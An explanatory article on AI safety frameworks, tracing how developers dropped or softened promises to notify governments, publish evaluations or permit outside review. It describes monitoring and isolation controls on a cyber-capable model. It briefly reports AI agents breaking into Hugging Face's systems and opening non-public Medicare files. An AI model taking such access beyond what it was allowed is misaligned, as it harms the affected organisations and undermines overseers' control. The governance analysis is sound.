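# Dropped promises to notify governments, publish results or consult outside experts in AI safety frameworks

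## What safety frameworks promise to people outside the company

A safety framework sets out how an AI developer will look for severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. These risks include help with a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and a model that speeds up AI research beyond what people can keep track of. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had a framework by December 2025.

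Developers wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, though laws in the European Union and California now refer to them. Developers can also rewrite them, and several have done so repeatedly. Some of the promises involve people outside the company, such as warning a government about a dangerous model or letting outside experts examine it. These may be the first that developers drop when a framework becomes inconvenient. Testing this requires knowing what the developers promised, to whom, and in which version.

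Most frameworks center on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and the safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model reaches it. OpenAI uses two levels. According to extracts that METR reproduces, OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the Critical level it needs safeguards while the model is still in development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step.

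The safeguards had started earlier. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be this capable, and from then on it required automated monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

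### Where the frameworks came from

AI companies made their first joint promises about outsiders slightly before the frameworks appeared. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They undertook to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, which means attacking a model to find its dangerous behaviour. They also undertook to publish a report for each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the uses it was unfit for. The commitment on informing governments was the vaguest, and it named no event that would oblige a company to notify them. The companies would work towards sharing information with governments and one another, through a forum they would set up or join, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

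None of this required a framework. The idea for one came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits with the original proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic adopted the first such policy within months of the White House meeting. OpenAI described its own plan in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. It presented the beta as connected with its July commitments.

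The Seoul summit of May 2024 moved the publishing of safety frameworks from a practice of a few companies toward an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and by METR's count four more have joined since. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

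The signatories promised much less about outsiders. They would take account of evaluations by independent testers and by their home governments "as appropriate". They would be open with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again as appropriate. They would also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public helped judge their models' risks, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it.

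The words "if at all" mean that a company could honour the last commitment by stating that no outsider takes part. The Seoul summit thus created a fairly firm expectation that a developer would have a framework, but let the developer decide how much of it would involve people outside the company. Many of the specific promises to outsiders that developers later edited were therefore ones the summit had not required.

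The Paris deadline prompted companies to publish. Google DeepMind's second version and the first texts from Meta, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all date from February 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its Bletchley and Seoul commitments the same month. Still, twelve published frameworks for twenty signatories is a middling record. Counting similar documents from IBM and Samsung, which METR mentioned in its March 2025 edition but left out of its twelve, makes it a little better.

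### Inward-facing and outward-facing promises

Most promises in a framework are either inward-facing or outward-facing, depending on who learns or gains something when the developer keeps them. Inward-facing promises inform or benefit the developer's own staff and managers, while outward-facing promises give someone outside the company information, access or protection.

The Astra case includes both internal safeguards and public disclosure. OpenAI carries out the safeguards on its own computers, by isolating the model from the internet and monitoring its activity. If it had done this without telling the public that the model had reached the Critical level, nobody outside the company would have known that the safeguards were due or been able to ask whether they were in place.

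In the test, protection makes a promise outward-facing only if it goes to an identifiable group of outsiders who depend on that particular promise. If any benefit to the world counted, every promise in a framework would face outward and the distinction would be useless. Securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft protects everybody, for example, and so does refusing to release a dangerous model. Weight security is therefore inward-facing, as are internal sign-off and the conditions for halting training.

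Four kinds of promise face outward.

The first is notification. The developer commits to telling an authority, without being asked, when a stated event occurs, such as a model crossing a threshold. The promise is valuable because an authority cannot ask about a model it does not know about.

Developers also promise to publish evaluation results. They mostly publish them in a system card (some companies call it a "model card"), a report that comes out with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published periodic Risk Reports, which cover the risks of its models and its measures against them.

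The third kind is a promise to test derivative versions, which are models made from another model. Someone may fine-tune the original, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. They may also distil it, by training a smaller model on its outputs, or quantise it, by storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power to run. This only just counts as a promise to outsiders, since the developer can test these versions alone and tell no one the result. But the people with most at stake are an identifiable group outside the company, those who use the altered version or are exposed to what others do with it. A clean result for the original model may not hold for their version, and they have no other assurance that anyone checked. Testers also fine-tune models internally for elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most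 a model can do, so a framework that mentions fine-tuning may be referring to elicitation or to the testing of derivative versions.

The last promise is to let outsiders check the company's work. In an external review, outside experts examine a model, its evaluations, its safeguards or the developer's assessment of the risk. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its own framework says. A company can pass one and fail the other. For example, outside biologists might find a model's safeguards excellent while an auditor finds that the company skipped half the tests it had promised to run.

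Existing catalogues of frameworks tend not to separate promises to outsiders from internal oversight. METR sorts the frameworks' contents into nine common elements, and most of what interests outsiders falls under one of them, "Accountability". METR found that element in ten of the twelve frameworks in March 2025 and in all twelve by December, with xAI's and Nvidia's as the additions. The increase doesn't necessarily show progress towards outside scrutiny, because the element covers both internal and external oversight, and a company can be counted as having it if it sets up a committee of its own employees.

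### Who receives the promises

Some promises are made to the public. Others make sense only if a competent body exists to receive a warning or run a test, and in 2023 governments had almost no such bodies.

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test and research advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials, and focused it more on crime and national security.

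The American counterpart changed more. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and made it the industry's main federal contact for testing. CAISI concentrates on demonstrable national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems. It is also charged with resisting what the department regards as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. So a developer that promised in 2024 to keep "the AI Safety Institute" informed was referring to a body whose name and priorities changed within a year.

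Neither institute began as a regulator, and both have depended largely on developers' willingness to hand over their models, so a sentence in a voluntary framework can matter to them.

METR is the best known of the private evaluators. It started as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It tests what models can do on their own, in some cases before release and by arrangement with the developer. It is unusual in that it proposed the idea of frameworks, catalogues them, and does the kind of outside testing that some of them call for.

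### The versions so far

Checking whether a developer dropped a promise requires comparing dated versions of its framework. The table lists the main public versions from six developers. The exact dates for Anthropic come from the version list that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, except for version 3.4, which followed in July.

| Developer | Framework | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
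| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 2.0, 15 October 2024; 2.1, 31 March 2025; 2.2, 14 May 2025; 3.0, 24 February 2026; 3.1, 2 April 2026; 3.2, 29 April 2026; 3.3, 26 May 2026; 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025; 3.0, September 2025; 3.1, April 2026 |
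| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025; latest June 2026 (five versions in all) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |

The totals agree with those in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected every public version he could find from twelve developers. He also found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, which a table of version numbers misses.

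Version numbers are also a poor guide to how important a change is. Anthropic used version 2.2 to amend a footnote about which insiders its security standard had to withstand. In version 3.2, another point release, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Readers can tell whether an edit softened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document only by comparing the wording.

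OpenAI's row may soon need another entry, because on 18 August 2026 the company announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. By then, its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence had suggested that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite, already under way, of a document that mostly dates from 2023. That date is a bit loose, since OpenAI had replaced the beta in April 2025 and changed the list of risks it tracks, dropping persuasion among others.

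In the announcement, OpenAI describes isolation, monitoring and alignment training in detail, all of which are internal measures. One sentence covers the role of outsiders in the new approach. In it, OpenAI wrote that it intends "to involve external organizations" and to share more of what it learns. OpenAI named no organisation and gave no date for the new text.

OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by 18 November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published that day, describes practices the company had adopted since the summer that one would expect a new version to contain, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed) and frontier training with no live internet access. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its title with a Microsoft document, on 28 May, before the announcement, to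 explain how its practices fit the new laws. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said at the time "remains the foundation". Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is therefore still the text to check OpenAI's promises against, even though the company has said that it needs an approach that goes beyond it.

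## What counts as dropping a promise

An edit to a framework matters here if it changes what someone outside the company can expect. New section numbers, updated cross-references and rewording at the same strength don't change what the company has promised. Most of the rules for telling these edits apart come from Zhu's codebook for comparing versions, which covers every kind of promise in a framework.

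The comparison matches each promise in the older version with the passage on the same subject in the newer one, wherever that passage appears. If the new passage binds the company less, the company has softened the promise, and if it binds the company more, the company has strengthened it. A promise that now appears only in another of the company's documents has moved. If nothing replaces it in any document, the company has removed it. A promise in the newer version with no counterpart in the older one is an addition.

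A company drops a promise completely when it removes the promise from its safety framework, and partly when it softens the promise. Moving a promise to another document counts as dropping it only if the new document binds the company less or reaches fewer of the people who relied on the promise.

Whether a promise counts as removed or weakened depends on what counts as its successor. Zhu first coded OpenAI's 2023 promise to keep enabling external research and government access as removed. He later changed this to weakened, because version 2 still had a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. An official who had been counting on the access might still consider the promise removed.

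### The ladder of obligation

Suppose a developer promises, "We will notify the national AI institute within 72 hours if a model crosses a threshold." The simplest way to soften this promise is to change the verb. Zhu ranks verbs in four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must", "will" and "commit to"; "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to"; "may", "could" and "consider"; and "recommend" and "encourage".

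If a company changes "we will notify the national AI institute within 72 hours" to "we aim to notify" it within that time, the institute still knows what to expect. But a late notice no longer shows that the company broke its commitment, as long as the company tried to meet the deadline.

When a company writes "We may notify the national AI institute," the institute learns only that the company has thought about notifying it, since the company was already free to do so. Lawyers call a promise illusory when its wording leaves the person making it entirely free not to keep it, and they don't regard it as a promise.

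A company that replaces its promise to notify a national AI institute with "We recommend that developers notify their national AI institutes" no longer promises anything about its own conduct. The new wording can still look more ambitious because it covers the whole industry. Zhu codes a promise moved to a framework's own recommendations section as "relocated", but "softened" describes it better from the institute's side, since nobody now has to send the notice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) describe Anthropic recasting some of its security commitments as industry-wide recommendations.

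A qualifier can weaken a promise even when the verb is strong. "We will notify the national AI institute, as appropriate" has about the same force as "we may notify", because the company decides what is appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development.

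### Promises that shrink while the verb stays the same

A company can also keep the word "will" and change another part of the promise. In Zhu's codebook, a change is material if it alters the strength of the obligation, the scope, the trigger, the actor, how much the company discloses, or the consequence. He counts outside parties under "actor". For promises to outsiders, it helps to separate who performs the promise from who receives it.

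| What changes | Revised promise | What the institute loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We will notify the national AI institute within 72 hours if a model **we have released** crosses a threshold." | Any warning about models still in development or in use only inside the company |
| Trigger | "We will notify the national AI institute within 72 hours if a model crosses **our highest threshold**." | Any warning at the lower thresholds, which a model normally reaches first |
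| Actor | "**Our industry association** will notify the national AI institute within 72 hours if a model crosses a threshold." | A company it can hold responsible if no notice arrives |
| Recipient | "We will notify **our board** within 72 hours if a model crosses a threshold." | The whole promise, which now faces inward |
| Disclosure | "We will notify the national AI institute within 72 hours if a model crosses a threshold, **without identifying the model or the threshold**." | The details it would need to decide what to do |
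| Consequence | "If a model crosses a threshold, we will **meet within 72 hours to consider** notifying the national AI institute." | The automatic warning |

Every version in the table still contains "will" and "72 hours", so someone skimming the new framework could easily miss the difference. Replacing "within 72 hours" with "promptly" would also weaken the consequence, because the institute could no longer say exactly when a notice became late.

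Suppose the company had promised to notify "national authorities, including the AI institute", and then deleted the institute's name. Zhu treats this as a material change, because a list after "including" guarantees that the promise covers everything on it. Names after "such as" or "for example" are only illustrations, so deleting one doesn't change what the promise covers. This distinction comes from legal drafting and is a little too fine for a voluntary document. The institute has reason to ask why its name was removed in either case.

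### Hard cases

Some companies describe what they do instead of promising to do it. Suppose a company changes "we will notify" to "we notify". Zhu puts present-tense statements of practice on the top rung with "will", because policy documents normally use the present tense for standing rules. That seems right if the sentence keeps its trigger and deadline, although the company could now argue that it was only describing its practice at the time. Losing those details is a bigger danger than changing the tense. "We work closely with national AI institutes" also has a verb on the top rung, but it no longer promises notification because it has no trigger, deadline or message to send.

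A company can also replace a vague duty with a precise but narrower one. For example, the old text might read "We will keep governments informed about dangerous capabilities", and the new text might be the 72-hour promise. The old duty covered more governments and more kinds of information, but it was nearly impossible to break, since almost any contact would count as keeping a government informed. Stelling and colleagues criticize vague commitments because outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept them. Under Zhu's rules, the narrower scope makes the edit a softening. A fair description of the edit has to say both that it is nearly all gain for the institute and that every other government loses what little it had.

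Other edits strengthen a promise in one respect and weaken it in another. "We will notify the national AI institute within 24 hours if a model crosses our highest threshold" promises faster notice but covers fewer events. Zhu codes all such changes as weakened and flags them as mixed. The "weakened" label fits here, since faster notice about models above the highest threshold doesn't make up for no notice about the rest. It fits less well if the company also promises to notify a second country's institute but extends its deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The rule keeps coding consistent across many promises, but for any single promise it is safer to state each change than to rely on the label.

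A company that deletes its promise to notify a government institute has dropped the promise, even if it keeps sending notices. It can now stop sending them without editing its framework, and the institute would have no text to point to. Any account of the deletion should still mention the continuing notices, because they are some evidence of the company's intentions.

A company can also do the reverse and stop sending notices while leaving the promise in its framework. This is harder to detect, because comparing versions of the framework wouldn't reveal it. The institute couldn't tell either, since it would receive no notice whether no model had crossed a threshold or the company had failed to report one that did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says outside checks of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised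 external audits exist. It also cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The promise's presence in the framework is therefore weak evidence that the company still keeps it.

### Dropped, broken and lapsed promises

A company drops a promise when it edits the promise out of its framework, whether or not anything has triggered it. If the promise is still in force and the company fails to act when an event triggers it, such as by withholding a promised notice, the company has broken the promise. A promise can also lapse, because the event that would trigger it can no longer occur or because nobody is left to receive what was promised.

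The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, defines a condition as an uncertain event that must occur before a party has to perform, unless something excuses its absence. Crossing a threshold is a condition in this sense. If none of a company's models has crossed one, the company owes the institute no notice, so staying silent doesn't break the promise. If the company stops developing AI altogether, the promise lapses, even if the framework stays on its website for years. The promise would also lapse if the government abolished the institute without replacing it. It did not lapse when the American institute changed its name in 2025, because the renamed body can still receive a notice.

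A company can also make a promise lapse on purpose. It could leave the promise to notify a government unchanged but, elsewhere in the framework, raise the threshold that triggers notification so high that no model will plausibly reach it. This should count as dropping the promise, and to catch it a reader has to compare the definitions as well as the promises.

The contract analogy works less well for dropping a promise. LexisNexis' *Commercial Transactions Excuses for Nonperformance* lists later agreements between the parties, such as modifications and waivers, among the reasons a party may be excused from performing. Both sides have to agree to those, whereas a company can change its framework without the institute's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this point about AI companies' voluntary commitments in general. When Anthropic revised its policy in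 May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

Under a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, according to Zhu. Stelling and colleagues note that the law also provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. So a company that expects to miss its 72-hour deadline has a reason to delete that promise beforehand. It would have to justify the change publicly, but it might avoid a fine.

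If a model crosses the threshold on Monday and on Tuesday the company deletes its promise to notify, the company still has a duty to notify because the crossing came first. Staying silent through Thursday would break the old promise, whatever the new text contains.

### Candour about discretion

Critics often use "broken" for promises that a company has openly withdrawn, and much of the argument over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was about whether that word was fair. The main promise in dispute was to pause development or deployment if the required safeguards weren't ready. That promise concerned the company's internal decisions, but the arguments apply equally to a company that changes "we will notify" to "we may notify".

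Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Writing for himself, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the text had warned it might give up key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for making the policy seem more binding than it was. One objection was that regulators would now conclude that companies weren't going to take the most demanding measures on their own. Karnofsky replied that this conclusion was true and that he saw little value in keeping regulators from noticing it.

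The same reasoning can favour "may". If a company always meant to decide case by case whether to warn the institute, "will" is misleading, and the institute might plan around warnings that never come. With "may", the institute at least knows it needs other sources of information.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more positively, partly because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. They also note that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened this exception considerably. This weakens Karnofsky's "always", since Anthropic had more discretion in 2026 than it had claimed in 2023.

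On the other side, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of silently breaking its promise later. But he concluded that only statements of intent were left, and that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed". Oliver Habryka, a critic he quotes at length, said that, as a result, nobody could now complain to Anthropic that it had broken a commitment. Habryka also reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions. If they did, then by dropping the written promise Anthropic arguably also broke a spoken promise to keep it.

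This reply is convincing about "may" but goes too far if it covers every promise that a company can revise. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed about a year to get it, so "revise anytime" describes the process poorly. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz also quotes, conceded that no version had made clear what a "commitment" was. He suggested the phrase "committed to under this policy". Mowshowitz rejected it, but it is a reasonable reading of "will" in a framework, meaning that the promise binds the company while that version is in force. During that time, the institute can hold the company to its 72 hours, and the company has to edit a public document to get out of them. If the framework says "may", the institute has neither protection, however honest the reasons for choosing that word.

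Candour also requires the company to tell people about the change. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weakening when a developer publishes no changelog and no justification. A company that changes "will" to "may" and leaves the edit out of its changelog is hardly being candid. The claim must also fit the company's record. If the old text allowed no exceptions and the company had sent a notice every time a model crossed a threshold, then "may" gives the company discretion it didn't have before.

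## Promises to notify governments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a one-sentence promise to tell the US government when one of its models needed stronger protections than usual. The current policy has no similar promise. Google DeepMind has a weaker promise, whose wording has barely changed through two revisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has never included one.

A notification promise has five parts: the event that triggers the notice, the recipient, the content, the deadline, and the strength of the commitment. If the text leaves out a part, the company decides it. For example, a promise with no deadline lets the company choose when to send the notice.

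Notifying a government differs from giving a government institute access to test a model, because an institute with access has to find the danger itself and may be looking for something else. A company that publishes a finding tells every government at once, but often only when it releases the model, and without the details that would help an attacker. A notice can reach officials earlier and include those details.

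### Anthropic's notice to the US government

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default for all the company's models. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections if, for instance, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2.

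The promise was strong because it used "will" with no qualifier and applied even without proof that a model was dangerous. If testing couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that this uncertainty might last for a substantial period with some models. It would therefore have notified officials about models that might have crossed a threshold, as well as those that clearly had.

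Anthropic didn't specify what the notice would contain or when it would send one, so a one-line email after a model's release would have kept the promise. It aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, but it didn't tie the notice to that month or to the release date.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. The triggering event came later that month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The promise probably predates version 2.2, since the changelog lists no change to it in 2.1 or 2.2.

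Anthropic offered the government a little more in two footnotes to version 2.2, though neither was a firm promise. If it decided not to release a model publicly, it expected it would "likely" share the evaluation details with a US government entity instead. This covered models that the public might never hear about. Anthropic also planned to share its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes, and to keep the list updated.

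Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not include the notice or the two footnotes. The closest passage covers models that could help expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen, write policy recommendations on detecting and responding to them, and share both with policymakers. That would be useful to a government, but Anthropic could do it without telling officials that a particular model had reached the threshold.

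Anthropic partly made up for the loss in version 3.0 by promising public Risk Reports every three to six months, which discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. It also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. These promises have deadlines, which the old notice lacked. But officials get the same redacted text as everyone else, and they have to notice its publication themselves. Anthropic sends a less redacted version to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, its staff and any external reviewers, but the policy doesn't list any government as a recipient.

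The substitute has since narrowed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the 30-day rule for internal models covers risks from misaligned AI and from automated research, but no longer covers chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic built a model that could help someone make a pathogen and used it only inside the company, Version 2.2 would have required a notice to the US government. Version 3.4 requires neither a notice nor a prompt public analysis, unless the model also poses one of the other two risks.

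The notification promise therefore counts as removed, although part of the information is still published. Judging by their changelog entries, the revisions between 3.0 and 3.4 didn't restore the promise. The entry for 3.0 doesn't mention the deletion. It calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate announcement.

Anthropic may have dropped the promise for an innocent reason. Version 3.0 stopped using AI Safety Levels to define future safeguards, so a promise triggered by protections "stronger than ASL-2" no longer fitted the policy. By then the trigger was also out of date, because ASL-3 protections had become routine for the company's leading models. But Anthropic could have tied the notice to any of the capability thresholds in the new policy's table.

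Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite doesn't explain the deletion well either. The company reasoned that if it paused to put safeguards in place while its competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing, but it hardly applies to notifying an official, which takes little time and gives competitors no advantage. A better explanation may be that Anthropic wanted to keep the policy focused on its "most central measures" and deal with legal duties in separate documents, which would suggest it didn't consider the notice central.

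### Google DeepMind's clause on government authorities

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) made no promise to notify governments. In its list of future work, the company wrote that it was exploring internal policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". It might alert them when a model met an evaluation threshold, which the company sets to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In some cases, it might also share its plans for reducing the risk and the results of those plans.

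Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) made a qualified commitment to notify governments. If the company assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold, and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to" share information with "appropriate government authorities" where doing so would help the development of safe AI. The information may include the model's relevant characteristics, evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality and security.

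Version 1.0 contained no such promise. The company's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), didn't list the clause among the key updates but restated it near the end as an example of working with partners. The company had been exploring an alert at the evaluation threshold, before a model was dangerous. The clause in version 2.0 applies later, after a model has reached the critical level, and only if the safeguards don't deal with the risk.

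The word "unmitigated" limits the promise most. The framework allows general release only after the company has judged a model's safeguards adequate, so a released model shouldn't meet the condition unless those safeguards fail. A model still in development could meet it, because the framework requires safeguards against misuse for release but not for further development. Google DeepMind also decides whether the risk is material, which authority is appropriate and whether sharing would help, and it says only that it will "aim to" share information. It is therefore hard to imagine how an outsider could show that the company had broken this promise.

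Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept the clause with minor changes. "Information" became "relevant information", and the purpose changed from helping "the development of safe AI" to helping the "safety of frontier AI". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) changed only the spelling of "organisations" to "organizations" in the corresponding section.

Yet version 3.1 did narrow the promise, through a definition elsewhere in the document. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had a critical level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company couldn't rule out their seriously undermining human control. Version 3.1 describes the same ability in nearly the same words but calls it a Tracked Capability Level, a new, lower category for "significant" rather than severe risks. The clause on notifying government authorities still refers only to critical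 levels, so it no longer covers the stealth level.

In the changelog for 3.1, Google DeepMind says it merged its misalignment category with AI research and created the new level, but it doesn't mention the effect on disclosure to governments. That effect isn't apparent from comparing the two versions' disclosure sections alone. The practical loss is probably small, because version 3.0 described its misalignment levels as illustrative and a notice would still have required an unmitigated and material risk. Models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research remain at the critical level, partly because of misalignment risks.

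### xAI and the developers with no promise to drop

Of these promises, only xAI's had a real deadline. Its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event. The trigger was an approaching event, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind based theirs on what a model can do. xAI could have had a model that reached every threshold in the industry without having to tell anyone, provided nobody seemed about to use it for harm.

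The draft also covered only future models that xAI hadn't begun developing, so the promise applied to no existing model when xAI published it. xAI planned to update the draft within three months, but the August version came about six months after it.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, no longer restricts itself to future models. But it introduces its contents as thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize". That "may" covers every procedure in the document, so even an unchanged notification clause would have become weaker. The company later renamed the document, as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and the June 2026 version takes some of its terms from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A looser introduction and a new name aren't enough to show that xAI removed the promise to notify immediately, and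 it would be wrong to count it as removed on that basis.

OpenAI had no comparable promise to remove, because neither public version of its Preparedness Framework commits the company to telling a government that a model has crossed a threshold. The 2023 beta's promise to keep enabling government access was about testing. OpenAI covers "model reporting" and "incident response" only in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the new laws.

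The first frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all from February 2025, also appear to have no notification promise. They discuss governments in general terms. Microsoft's February 2026 framework is typical in looking forward to "further collaboration across industry, government, and civil society" without specifying a trigger or deadline.

| Developer and text | Event | Recipient | Content | Deadline | Strength |
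|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 | A model needs more than ASL-2 protections | A relevant US government entity | Unspecified | None | "Will" |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 | No promise | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | No promise; exploring alerts at evaluation thresholds | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.1 | A model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk | Appropriate government authorities | May include model details, test results and plans | None | "Aim to", where it would help safety |
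| xAI, February 2025 draft | An imminent threat of a seriously harmful event | Law enforcement | Unspecified | "Immediately" | "Would", for future models only |
| OpenAI, beta and version 2 | No promise | – | – | – | – |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, first frameworks | No promise apparent | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic's promise was the only one in the table that used a firm verb and named a trigger an outsider could recognise. It is also the only one that a developer has clearly removed. This fits the claim that promises to outsiders are easy to cut, but one removal is very little evidence. Google DeepMind's clause suggests another possibility, that a promise survives because it requires so little of the company.

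### The changing American recipient

For part of this period, the US government required notices instead of depending on companies to volunteer them. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

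Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

The reporting duty and Anthropic's promise had different triggers. The order's trigger was the amount of computing power used to train a model, which a company knows before training starts, so nobody had to decide whether the model was dangerous. But a smaller model can also be dangerous, and the order would not have covered it. Anthropic's promise could apply to such a model, but only after the company had tested it and reached a conclusion.

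President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. After that, federal officials had to rely much more on companies' voluntary promises to tell them about dangerous models unprompted. Anthropic's promise therefore became more important, and the company left it in place for another 13 months. The agreements that gave the US institute access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI made up for the loss somewhat, since officials who test a model may discover the danger themselves.

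Anthropic's promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" could also survive a change of government. It didn't name the AI Safety Institute, so it needed no edit when the institute changed its name in 2025. But because the wording was so general, no particular office could say that Anthropic owed it a notice.

Federal policy was changing again by the summer of 2026, so a company promising that June to notify the federal government would have had good reason not to name a specific office. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates a new White House executive order on AI innovation and security to 1 June. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework the next day, and two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had a bipartisan bill in draft.

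### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

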